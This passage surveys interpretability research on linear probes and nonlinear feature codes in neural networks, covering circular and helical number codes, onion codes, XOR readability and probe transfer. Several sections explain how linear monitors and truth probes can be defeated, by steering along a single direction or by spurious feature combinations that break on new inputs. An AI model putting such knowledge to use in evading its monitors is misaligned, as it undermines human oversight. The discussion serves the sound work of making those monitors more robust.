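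Days of the week repeat, so a single direction from "early" to "late" would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they took the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped similar ones, and examined the activations each group could reconstruct. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in order, as did the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the 20th century.

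Engels and colleagues then tested whether models compute with these circles. They asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and "What month is four months from January?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can contain this structure without being able to use it for the task.

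To intervene, they reduced the activations at the day's token to the five directions with the most variation (the principal components) and fitted a linear map from these to the day's position on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). They then moved the activations to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. If the model computes with the circle, its answer should change to match the new day. They measured how much the edit shifted the model's output from the original answer towards the new one. In early layers, the edit had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day, and usually more than replacing all five principal components.

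They also moved the activations to points inside and outside the circle that no weekday occupies. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" fell closer to Monday on the circle, and "very late on Tuesday" fell closer to Wednesday. This suggests the circle represents continuous time and not just seven labels.

Linear probes can still answer many questions about the day. Engels and colleagues found the circle with a linear map, so a linear probe can tell whether the day falls within any given run of consecutive days. The activations also have thousands of dimensions, and the seven days are unlikely to lie exactly in a plane. If their average activations are in general position, a linear probe can also separate sets of non-consecutive days, such as "Tuesday or Friday". In practice, its accuracy on these sets would depend on how large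 the differences outside the plane are compared with the variation between sentences.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah warns against dismissing those differences as noise. He points out that neighbouring points on a curve have nearly parallel vectors, which makes them hard to tell apart. A network may bend the curve into extra dimensions to separate them, so the part outside the main plane could be essential.

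Olah also argues that a circle is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. He takes the hypothesis to claim that a network combines features by adding their vectors ("composition as addition") and that a longer vector means a stronger or more confident feature ("intensity as scaling"). Neither claim requires a feature to be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. The circles also fit the earlier definition of a linear representation if we count cos θ and sin θ as the features.

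Numbers have a similar but richer code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activations for a number a as a sum of nine fixed vectors, multiplied by

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The term a gives a straight line and each pair of cosine and sine gives a circle, so together they trace a helix. The circle with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so a number's position on it corresponds to its last digit.

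To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on one addition problem, replaced the activations for its first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. The score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations for the different number. Using the first nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having many free parameters. For some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the models probably encode numbers in other ways too.

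A linear probe can read many properties of a number a from the helix. It can use the straight line to tell whether a is greater than 50, and the circle for the last digit to tell whether a ends in 7. It can tell whether a is even from the coordinate cos(πa), which is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A clock face has no such coordinate, so a linear probe could not read from it whether the hour is even. The helix has no circle with a period of three, so a linear probe restricted to the helix would have almost no signal for predicting whether a number is divisible by 3.

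The sum of two numbers is another matter, because adding angles requires products:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For T = 2, the sines are zero at whole numbers, which leaves cos(π(a + b)) = cos(πa) cos(πb). This is XOR again, since a + b is odd exactly when only one of a and b is odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token, and that layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b. In some layers, this nine-parameter helix fitted the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did. If they are right, a linear probe for whether the sum is odd should do much better after layer 18 than before layer 14.

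### Position as magnitude

Linear probes fail almost completely on some recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single vector of activations, its state, after each one. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to repeat a random sequence of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Each network had to read the whole sequence before repeating any of it, so its state after reading had to contain every token and its position. Networks with 48 to 1,024 activations all learned the task, with accuracies from 95% to 100%.

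The smallest networks use the same vector for a token at every position but scale it differently depending on the position. Csordás and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified network that multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.16 and so on, then adds the results. The first token contributes most to the sum. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs that token, receives it back as its next input, and subtracts its vector from the sum. The second token now contributes most, so the network can output it next, a process Csordás and colleagues compare to peeling an onion.

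A linear probe can fail even when one activation encodes only two tokens. Let each token be +1 or −1, and let the activation be h = x₁ + 0.4x₂. The four possible values of h are −1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.4. The sign of h gives x₁. At these values x₂ is −1, +1, −1 and +1, so no single threshold on h can separate its two values, and the best threshold classifies three of the four correctly. A decoder that first finds x₁ and subtracts it from h is left with 0.4x₂, whose sign gives x₂.

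Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the state. One of them, the onion probe, repeatedly identifies the dominant token and subtracts a scaled vector for it. The accuracies were:

| Activations in the network | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

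In the network with 64 activations, the MLP probe was almost as bad as the linear one at recovering the sequence from the state, although the network itself could repeat the sequence 97% of the time. The failure of a small MLP probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, at least when recovering it takes several steps.

Interventions gave similar results. To replace one token with another, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. This worked 87% of the time in the network with 64 activations. Exchanging the part of the state that lies in a fixed linear subspace for each position never worked in that network. In the largest network, exchanging subspaces always worked, but the scaled edit also worked 94% of the time, so the edit's success does not by itself show that a network uses an onion code. The failure of all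 the linear methods in the small networks is stronger evidence.

Lack of space did not force the networks to use the onion code, although the code does save space. It needs only 30 directions, whereas storing each combination of symbol and position in its own direction would take 30 × 9 = 270. Csordás and colleagues trained a network with 64 activations without feeding its outputs back in as inputs. It still solved the task, and a linear probe recovered the sequences with 89% accuracy. Without that feedback, the network could not peel off one token at a time, so it learned a more linear code.

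This also limits how far the result applies, because an onion code suits reading items in order but not looking up one item directly, which most features of a language model would require. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes too, since transformers have to fit very many features into relatively few activations, but the researchers did not test this. Nonlinear storage in a trained network doesn't always depend on sequences, though. For example, a small text classifier stores two features on one axis.

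### One direction, four behaviours

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If features behave as Olah describes, adding more of a feature's vector should produce more of the same behaviour, and adding two features' vectors should produce both behaviours. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, shows that neither result is guaranteed.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find a single vector v that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Adding α₁v, α₂v, α₃v or α₄v produces one of the four behaviours, such as writing responses with negative sentiment, without the other three. This contradicts "intensity as scaling". Hewitt also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task,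 which contradicts "composition as addition".

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because an optimiser searched thousands of dimensions for a vector with this strange property, and the model might never produce anything like it when processing ordinary text. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives are not clearly more natural. Averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are also odd objects, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that there may be a formal definition of naturalness that excludes these examples, and invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to provide one and show that it does so.

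The reply is a good argument against assuming that steering along a direction always has a simple effect, but it says less about how models encode their inputs. A steering experiment tests how the later layers process a given activation vector, whereas a probe tests which activation vectors the earlier layers produce for different inputs. Because the later layers are nonlinear, it is not very surprising that some direction has effects that change with steering strength. Hewitt's experiments could succeed even in a model that encodes every feature linearly in its activations on ordinary text, and Hewitt says that linear probes work well.

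The results do matter for a linear probe that monitors a steered model at the layer where the vector is added. If the activations without steering are h, the probe's output on the steered activations is

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v).

As α increases, the probe's output rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. Suppose the four strengths are in increasing order and the probe should detect the second behaviour. The probe's output would have to be above the threshold at α₂ but below it at both α₁ and α₃, which is impossible for the same reason that a linear probe cannot detect when a projection is close to zero. A probe at a later layer might still work, because by then the model has converted the different strengths into different behaviours.

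Hewitt concludes that safety researchers should expect a model to respond to interventions in complicated ways and should rely on strong evaluations rather than assuming linearity. That seems right for steering. The corresponding test for a monitor is its accuracy on new inputs, including inputs to a steered model if anyone plans to steer the model.

### Why so many features are linear

Despite these counterexamples, researchers have found many features to be linear. Lee and colleagues' 2026 survey lists examples in models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including the sentiment of film reviews, words' gender and number, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, political perspective, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. They count 11 papers with supporting examples and six with counterexamples, including those on circles, helices and onion codes.

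We can't infer from this tally what share of all features is linear. Researchers choose which features to study and often use methods that can only find directions, and the survey covers only work that explicitly refers to the linear representation hypothesis. It also lists more than 35 papers that assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. Lee and colleagues note that when a study doesn't try nonlinear alternatives, we can't rule out that they would have worked better.

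The survey also describes a case where linearity depends on the training data. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map from the activations for a country to those for its capital can approximate the relation between them. Researchers found no such map for companies and their chief executives, though earlier work had found that a model can learn both relations well. Linear maps tended to exist for pairs that often occur together in the training data. A failed linear map between two sets of activations is not the same as a failed probe, but if the same pattern holds for yes-or-no features, a probe that works for familiar subjects might do worse on obscure ones.

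There is also a theoretical reason to expect linear features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that most of a network's computation is linear. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations and then applies a nonlinear function, so it works much like a linear probe. If the activations contain a feature as a direction, a neuron can pick it up in one step by aligning its weights with that direction. If the feature is encoded nonlinearly, the network needs another step to convert it first. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can store and retrieve information nonlinearly over several layers, but their intuition is that this is generally inefficient.

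The argument is plausible, but it requires more than linear decodability. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that a later layer may be unable to use features that a linear probe can separate perfectly, because the gap between positive and negative examples can be arbitrarily small. There may then be no MLP that makes "both features are present" linearly separable in its output. The paper uses a stricter definition, in which a weighted sum of the activations must reproduce the feature's value to within a small error ε. Later layers can easily combine features that meet this definition.

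A nonlinear code may also take little extra computation to use. A transformer's MLP layers can compute the XOR of two linearly encoded features and write the result to the residual stream as a new direction. In a model with dozens of layers, one extra step may be worth it if the code saves space or makes a calculation such as addition easier. This fits the evidence from GPT-J, where several middle layers appear to convert the two numbers into their sum.

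Mathematical results that derive linear features from how language models are trained don't settle whether trained networks encode features nonlinearly, either. According to Lee and colleagues, these results apply only to the last layer, just before the model predicts a token. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and most of the nonlinear codes in the survey came from last layers. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem.

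The efficiency argument also applies only to features that later layers use. In Othello, the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. Othello-GPT can predict them all without computing any disc's colour, so training did not reward making colour readable in one step.

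## Why can a linear probe often read combinations the network has no use for?

Linear probes can sometimes read features that a network has no apparent reason to compute. In January 2024, Samuel Marks trained linear probes on a language model for the XOR of two unrelated properties of a sentence, such as which name it starts with and whether it contains "not". The probes scored close to 100% on balanced data, where they could not have exceeded 75% if the activations had contained only those two properties.

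A likely reason is that a probe adds up thousands of activations, so a very weak signal in each is enough for an accurate reading. Such signals can arise as by-products of other computation. Probe accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what a network has learned to represent than it might seem. These by-products can also make a probe fail on inputs that differ from its training data in a seemingly irrelevant way.

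### Alice, Bob and "not"

The experiment came out of a disagreement about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth probe without labels. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had guessed that when a language model encodes two features, a and b, linearly, it may often encode their XOR linearly too, even with no obvious need for it. He reasoned that separate directions for a, b and their XOR let later layers read any yes-or-no function of a and b with a weighted sum. Marks thought this very implausible and set out to refute it.

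Marks started with about 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and gave each negation the same name as its original. Every input had three yes-or-no features: whether it started with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He ran the inputs through the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and took the layer 14 activations for the final full stop. He then trained probes on 80% of the data with logistic regression and tested them on the other 20%. For every XOR he tried, he found a linear probe with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

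The XOR of truth and "not" is one of the less surprising results. It is true exactly when the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence denies it. A model has to compute this to classify the statement as true or false, so the XOR is a natural feature. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning. Neither does the XOR of the two final words in another of Marks's tests, where random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". A linear probe could still read that XOR.

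Overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The probes had only about 2,400 training statements, but Marks reported accuracy on held-out ones. Some statements may have been in the training set while their negations were in the test set, but that would have lowered the accuracy on "Alice" XOR "not", since a statement and its negation share a city and a name but have opposite labels.

Marks also subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each one's activation, and did the same for the statements without "not". This removed the average difference that a probe for "not" relies on, so that probe no longer worked. Probes for "Alice" XOR "not" still worked, because the XOR signal averages to zero within each group and subtracting the group's mean doesn't remove it.

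To check whether any network of this size would give the same result, Marks shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices. This destroys what the model learned but keeps many of the weights' statistics. Linear probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, since each word still had its own input vector. The probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy. So the XOR signal in the real model depends on training, and the network's size alone doesn't explain it.

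Other attempts gave weaker results. One researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon product reviews and probed a different, unreleased model. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90% accuracy, but accuracy for their XOR varied by layer and reached at most 75%. The researcher called this result preliminary. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, others found that the XOR probe exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at only one point in training.

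Marks's strongest results therefore come from one model and from short, uniform inputs. Real reviews vary in length, topic and style, and that variation could hide a weak XOR signal. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the Amazon result, since 100,000 examples are far more than Marks had. There is good evidence that linear probes can read some XORs that the model doesn't seem to need, but not that they can read every XOR.

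### Not every combination can be readable

Marks pointed out that if a model makes the XOR of any two readable features readable, the same should hold for XORs of more features. The XOR of a and b is itself a readable feature, so its XOR with c should also be readable, and so on. With n features, this gives about 2ⁿ combinations.

When n is large, no layer has enough activations for linear probes to read all 2ⁿ XORs of n features. The XORs can be written as a table with one row for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and one column for each XOR, with +1 or −1 in each cell to show whether that XOR is true for that input. If linear probes can read every column, then multiplying the activation vectors by the probes' weights and adding the probes' constants gives a table with the same signs. The rank of that table is at most the number of activations plus one. Jürgen Forster proved that any table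 with the same signs as an N × N table of +1s and −1s has a rank of at least N divided by the sign table's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The columns of the XOR table are perpendicular and each has length √N, so its norm is √N. With N = 2ⁿ, the layer therefore needs at least about 2^(n/2) activations.

A layer with 5,120 activations can't make all the XORs of 25 features readable without error, because that would take at least 2^12.5, or about 5,800, activations. But a hundred features have only 4,950 pairs, so the XOR of each pair could have its own direction in the layer even without superposition. Shah similarly expected many readable XORs of two features and few of three or more.

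### Weak signals add up

Code both features as +1 or −1 again, so that their XOR is the product ab, up to sign. The simplest explanation for a readable XOR is that the model writes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. Suppose it writes a along the vector u + δ when b is +1 and along u − δ when b is −1. Its contribution to the activations is then

a(u + bδ) = au + abδ.

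The second term is the product that a linear probe needs. It arises because the model does not keep the two features completely separate, not because the model computes XOR for some purpose.

Such interference can arise in many ways in a trained transformer. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier tokens, so a head that copies information about both features may pass on less about each when both are present. The features can also interfere in neurons that respond to both, because a ReLU's output for two inputs together is generally not the sum of its outputs for each.

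A probe can read ab even when the interference in each activation is tiny. Suppose ab shifts each activation up or down by 0.05, where 1 is the standard deviation of the noise in that activation. A probe that reads only one activation is right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A probe that reads all 5,120 activations can flip signs so that the shifts all go the same way, then add them up. The total shift is 5,120 × 0.05 = 256. If the noise is independent across activations, it grows only as the square root of their number, to about 72. The total shift is then 3.6 times the noise, and the probe is right more than 99.9% of the time.

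The probe also has to learn the right weights, even though each shift is too small to notice by looking at individual neurons. With 2,400 balanced training examples, a difference-of-means probe estimates each shift with an error of about 0.02, which is smaller than the shift itself, and its expected accuracy is still over 99.9%. In real activations, neurons share some of their noise, which makes adding up their signals less effective, so a real model would need a somewhat stronger signal.

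A second explanation is that the probe reads the combination from other features that the model does use. A model might compute "the person is Michael Jordan" from the first name "Michael" and the last name "Jordan". This is an AND, and a probe can combine it linearly with the two individual features to get XOR. The model is unlikely to have a feature for "starts with Alice and contains 'not'". But it may have many useful features that each correlate slightly with that combination, beyond their correlation with "Alice" and "not" separately, and a probe can add up those correlations. Marks thought this explanation the most likely, although he was surprised that it could produce nearly perfect accuracy for such arbitrary pairs.

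The model might also compute many combinations in its early layers, before it has processed the text enough to determine which ones are useful, and later layers may then pick those out. If so, models that developers have compressed, for example by training a small model to imitate a larger one, should have fewer unused XORs. In the specific case of negation, a model might learn to combine "not" with features in general, because it often needs to reverse something when "not" is present. That would account for "Alice" XOR "not" but not for "true" XOR "banana".

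### Circuits for AND also give XOR

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives some mathematical support for the last explanation. It proves that a wide enough layer of ReLU neurons with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, provided that each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and only a few are present at once.

The probe reads the AND of two features by taking the average activation of the neurons where both features have weights of the same sign and subtracting the average for the neurons where the signs differ. If neither feature is present, they contribute nothing to either average. If only one is present, the sign of the other's weight makes no difference, so the averages are equal. If both are present, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the others. With normally distributed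 weights of standard deviation 1 and no other features present, the averages are then about 0.80 and 0.33, a difference of 0.47. Other features add noise, which shrinks as the number of neurons grows.

A linear probe can then read XOR too, because XOR equals a + b − 2(a AND b) in this coding. The paper suggests this could explain Marks's result. It adds that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that the model uses the feature, since a random layer makes thousands of ANDs readable even though no later layer needs them.

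Neuroscientists have long used a similar idea. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes how random connections make neurons respond to mixtures of inputs, a property called nonlinear mixed selectivity. The resulting activity spreads over many dimensions, so a simple readout can sort the same inputs in many ways.

The random-layer theorem is hard to reconcile with Marks's shuffled model, in which a linear probe could not read the XOR. But the theorem applies only to wide enough layers, and it assumes that each feature is a separate input. In the shuffled model, information about "Alice" had to pass through many scrambled layers to reach the final full stop, and may have been too weak by then to produce a detectable product. A small test that fed random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random, untrained layers is consistent with this explanation.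 A linear probe could read the XOR of two entries if the input contained many copies of each, but not if each appeared only once. Trained transformers often store the same information redundantly, which may make their XORs easier to read.

Training can produce a similar circuit. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network with 1,000 ReLU neurons to output the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 features, with three features present at a time. Every neuron took part in computing every AND, although the network could have used a few neurons for each pair. Each neuron gave each feature one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern.

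For any two features, there are then four types of neuron. Ignoring the other features and using a bias of 0.05, their activations are:

| Features present | A: both weights positive | B1: only the first positive | B2: only the second positive | C: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
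| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B1 − B2) is 1 in the last row and 0 in the others, so it computes AND. The four columns are linearly independent, so any function of the two features is a weighted sum of them. XOR, for example, is (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C. A linear probe can therefore read XOR from these neurons, even though training rewarded the network only for AND.

However, a probe needs larger weights to read the XOR than to read one feature alone. A single-feature probe can use weights of at most 4 on the four types, whereas the XOR probe needs a weight of 13.3 on type C, and its weight vector is about 2.4 times as long overall. Newgas argues that this is why probes often generalise even though XORs are readable. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, so when a feature and an XOR predict the training labels equally well, the fitted probe should rely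 mostly on the feature.

Newgas's network had a use for every AND, but LLaMA-2 has no obvious use for a combination of "Alice" and "not". The circuit explains Marks's result only if LLaMA-2 also spreads unrelated features across the same neurons. This is plausible because spreading each feature across more neurons averages out noise, but nobody has found this circuit in a language model.

These explanations can all be partly right, and they all predict a weak XOR signal. Marks's data fit that prediction. "Not" appeared on the first principal component of the activations and "Alice" on the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

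### What this costs a probe on new inputs

A probe meant for an ordinary feature can pick up a readable XOR instead. Suppose someone trains a probe for truth, a, on statements that all share another property, b, such as being about geography. In this training set b is always +1, so ab equals a, and the training labels don't distinguish the two.

Let the activations be

h = αa u + βb v + γab w,

where u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length 1. The numbers α and γ measure the salience of a and ab, that is, how far each moves the activations. In the training data, the true and false examples differ along αu + γw, so both a difference-of-means probe and the boundary with the widest margin use that direction. The probe's score is

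(αu + γw)·h = α²a + γ²ab.

The score is a(α² + γ²) when b is +1 and a(α² − γ²) when b is −1. When b is −1, the two signals that reinforced each other in training work against each other.

If α and γ are equal, the score is zero whenever b is −1, so the probe does no better than chance on those inputs. If the XOR were more salient than a, the probe would be wrong on them more often than right. Marks doubted Shah mainly because probes trained on one kind of text often work reasonably well on another, which they couldn't do if every XOR were as salient as the features it combines.

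A moderate difference in salience solves most of the problem. If a is three times as salient as ab, the score falls from 9 + 1 = 10 to 9 − 1 = 8, so the probe loses 20% of its margin. If the margin in training was three standard deviations of the noise, the probe's error rate rises from about 0.13% to 0.8%, and it still gets more than 99% of the new examples right. If a is only twice as salient, the probe loses 40% of its margin.

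Shah replied to Marks that XORs should be less salient by default. If they arise by accident, their signal should be weaker than the signals that produce it, and weaker still for combinations of three or more features. If the model computes them because they are sometimes useful, most should still be less useful than the features they combine, so training should devote less of the network to them. Marks wondered what would determine which features a model makes salient, since some XORs are important features themselves. Shah thought an XOR's usefulness to the model was enough to explain its salience.

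Marks's transfer results fit this account. A truth probe trained only on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, but a probe trained on statements without "not" did worse on negated ones. One would expect the product of truth and "not" to be much more salient than the product of truth and "Alice", because the first indicates whether the city is in the named country and the second is useless to the model.

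However, small losses from several features add up. Suppose nine properties are constant in the training data and all of them change in the new data. If the product of each property with a is a third as salient as a, the score is proportional to 9 − 9 = 0, and the probe can only guess. This may be one reason probes tend to do worse the more the new data differ from the training data. Unequal noise can also increase the loss. If there is less noise along w than along u, logistic regression gives w more weight than its salience alone would suggest.

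The remedy is to vary b in the training data. If b is equally often +1 and −1 among both the true and the false statements, the product ab averages to zero in each group and the difference of means points along u. Developers don't have to do this separately for every possible combination of features, which Marks doubted anyone could do. If they vary the underlying properties independently of one another, all the products of those properties with a average out too. The number of properties to vary therefore grows with the number of features, not the number of their combinations. Knowing which properties to vary is harder, since a developer can't vary a property that nobody has thought of.

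Shah considered this an ordinary case of spurious correlation, because a and ab match perfectly in the training data. Marks accepted that description but thought the problem was new in practice. Researchers checking a dataset for confounders usually look for properties that correlate with the label. A property that never changes doesn't correlate with anything, so they would not normally see it as a risk.

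### When is a linear probe evidence of a linear representation?

The problem extends beyond XOR. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) start from a classical result about random feature maps, which pass an input through many random nonlinear functions. With enough of these functions, a weighted sum of their outputs can approximate almost any reasonably smooth property of the input to any accuracy. A linear probe computes such a weighted sum from a layer's activations, so in the limit its success shows only that the layer is wide.

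Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which most of the variation in the activations is a linear function of the properties, or factors, that a researcher cares about, such as the positions of the objects in a picture. A linear probe can succeed in both cases, so they propose three further tests.

The first, reverse predictivity, uses a linear map to predict the activations from the factors, the reverse of what a probe does, and measures the share of the activations' total variance that the prediction explains. In the earlier example of a weak XOR signal, where ab shifted each activation by 0.05, a probe could read the product with over 99.9% accuracy, yet the product explains only about 0.25% of the variance. The score also has a ceiling, because 12 factors can't explain more variance than the 12 largest principal components do. Kutluozen and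 colleagues therefore also report the score as a share of this ceiling, which makes different networks easier to compare.

The second test, spectral concentration, measures whether the factors account for the *largest* directions of variation. It takes the leading principal components, rescales them to count equally, and averages the share of each that is linear in the factors. The third test, transfer, trains a linear probe under one condition, such as one visual style, and tests it under another. This comes closest to the problem of a feature b that never changes in training.

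Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these tests in a simulation with two known factors. They passed the factors through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network. They left some networks untrained and trained others so that a linear readout could recover the factors. Once the networks were about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe could read the factors almost perfectly even from the untrained ones.

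The other measures distinguished the trained networks from the untrained ones. Reverse predictivity levelled off at about 0.2 in the untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.78 in networks trained without a penalty on large weights and 0.99 in networks trained with one, although linear probes recovered the factors equally well from both kinds of trained network. The two largest principal components contained 99.6% of the variance in the networks trained with the penalty, compared with 25% in the untrained ones. Transfer distinguished trained from untrained networks less well, because the untrained networks caught up at large widths.

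The effect of the penalty makes sense because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights. A network that has to keep its readout weights small therefore does better if it gives the factor a lot of variance. Newgas's argument about XOR relies on the same fact. But training a general-purpose model doesn't put this pressure on any particular factor that a researcher later probes.

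Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels. They drew cartoon scenes of four people and two animals in two visual styles, with 10,000 scenes in each, and probed for the 12 coordinates that give the figures' positions. For comparison, they used the same network with random weights:

| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the positions' variance that a linear probe predicts | 0.88 | 0.33 |
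| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration, 32 largest components | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of predicted and true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation when the style changes | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The last two rows use an average over the image's patches, while the other rows summarize the image differently. The first row exaggerates the gap because the probe's fixed penalty on large weights particularly disadvantaged the random network. With a penalty chosen to suit each network, the random network reached 0.66, but it was still much worse at locating the animals, which were small. Training still matters a great deal at the widths real models use, as it did in Marks's comparison with the shuffled LLaMA-2.

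But the trained model was also far from a linear world model. In one of the two styles, its reverse predictivity was 35% of the ceiling, compared with 5% for the random network. Five other image transformers also had higher reverse predictivity than their untrained versions, by at least 0.145. On photos of celebrities' faces, two trained models reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling, while their random versions reached 7 to 11%.

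The factors sometimes made up a smaller share of the activations in networks where probe accuracy was higher. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the share of the positions' variance that a linear probe could predict rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A larger model presumably encodes more about a picture, so the positions make up a smaller share of its activations. On two simpler image benchmarks, the trained network had higher probe accuracy than the random one but lower reverse predictivity. The random network's activations varied in only a few directions on these benchmarks, which makes it easier for a few factors to explain much of the variance.

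So a low score on the first two tests doesn't show that a linear probe has found a combination the network has no use for. If a language model encoded a thousand independent features equally strongly, each along its own perpendicular direction, each feature would explain only 0.1% of the variance. Yet all of them would be linearly represented, and the model might use them all. Kutluozen and colleagues note that their variance-based tests underrate features in superposition and features along curves. They tested only vision models, though they say the same tests apply to language models.

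Transfer is probably the most useful of the three for someone building a lie detector. Reverse predictivity depends on everything else the model encodes, most of which has nothing to do with lying. A transfer test directly measures whether a probe still works when the speaker, topic or format changes. If a truth probe has learned a mixture of a and ab, its scores should shrink towards the threshold when b changes, even if its accuracy has not yet fallen.

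## How can one find a feature that linear probes miss?

A nonlinear probe can show that the activations contain a feature that linear probes miss, and the shape of the probe's decision boundary can reveal how the network stores that feature. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* is a good example because its network is small and contains exactly one such feature. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained the network to predict eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether the text is a question, mentions a food or mentions a country. After one particular layer, the network encodes seven of the eight linearly. The puzzle is to find the other one and work out how the network represents it.

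### From a failed probe to a single axis

The network takes 384 numbers from an existing text encoder, passes them through five layers and classifies each feature correctly on more than 95% of texts. The layer being studied is the second, which has 64 activations. In a walkthrough posted in July 2026, one solver trained a logistic-regression probe and a small MLP probe on that layer for each feature. For seven features, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and the MLP probe had 0.987.

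The solver first checked whether "country" was a combination of two other features. If "country" were true exactly when "food" or "person" was true, for example, an MLP could compute it from two linear features, and no further explanation would be needed. The solver compared the country labels with the XOR, AND and OR of all 21 pairs of other features. The best of these 63 combinations agreed with "country" on 51.2% of texts, compared with 50% for guessing. This rules out a simple relation between the labels, but the activations turned out to mix "country" with another feature.

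In a plot of the activations, texts mentioning a country lay closer to the centre of the cloud than other texts. The solver tried two simple rules based on distance. The first assigned each text to the class with the nearer average and was right 49.5% of the time, because both classes have nearly the same average. The second ranked texts by the length of their activation vectors, which were shorter for country texts, and did better, with an AUROC of 0.79. So distance from the centre helped separate the classes, but apparently more in some directions than in others.

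A quadratic probe can give each direction its own importance. It adds products of pairs of activations to the usual weighted sum:

score = hᵀAh + w·h + b,

where A is a symmetric table of weights and hᵀAh is the sum of Aᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ over all pairs of activations. With 64 activations, the full version has 2,145 weights. The solver kept only the first eight principal components, which reduces the number to 45, and fitted the probe by logistic regression. The AUROC rose to 0.973. Two components were enough for 0.86 and about 12 gave 0.99, so the code takes up only a few dimensions.

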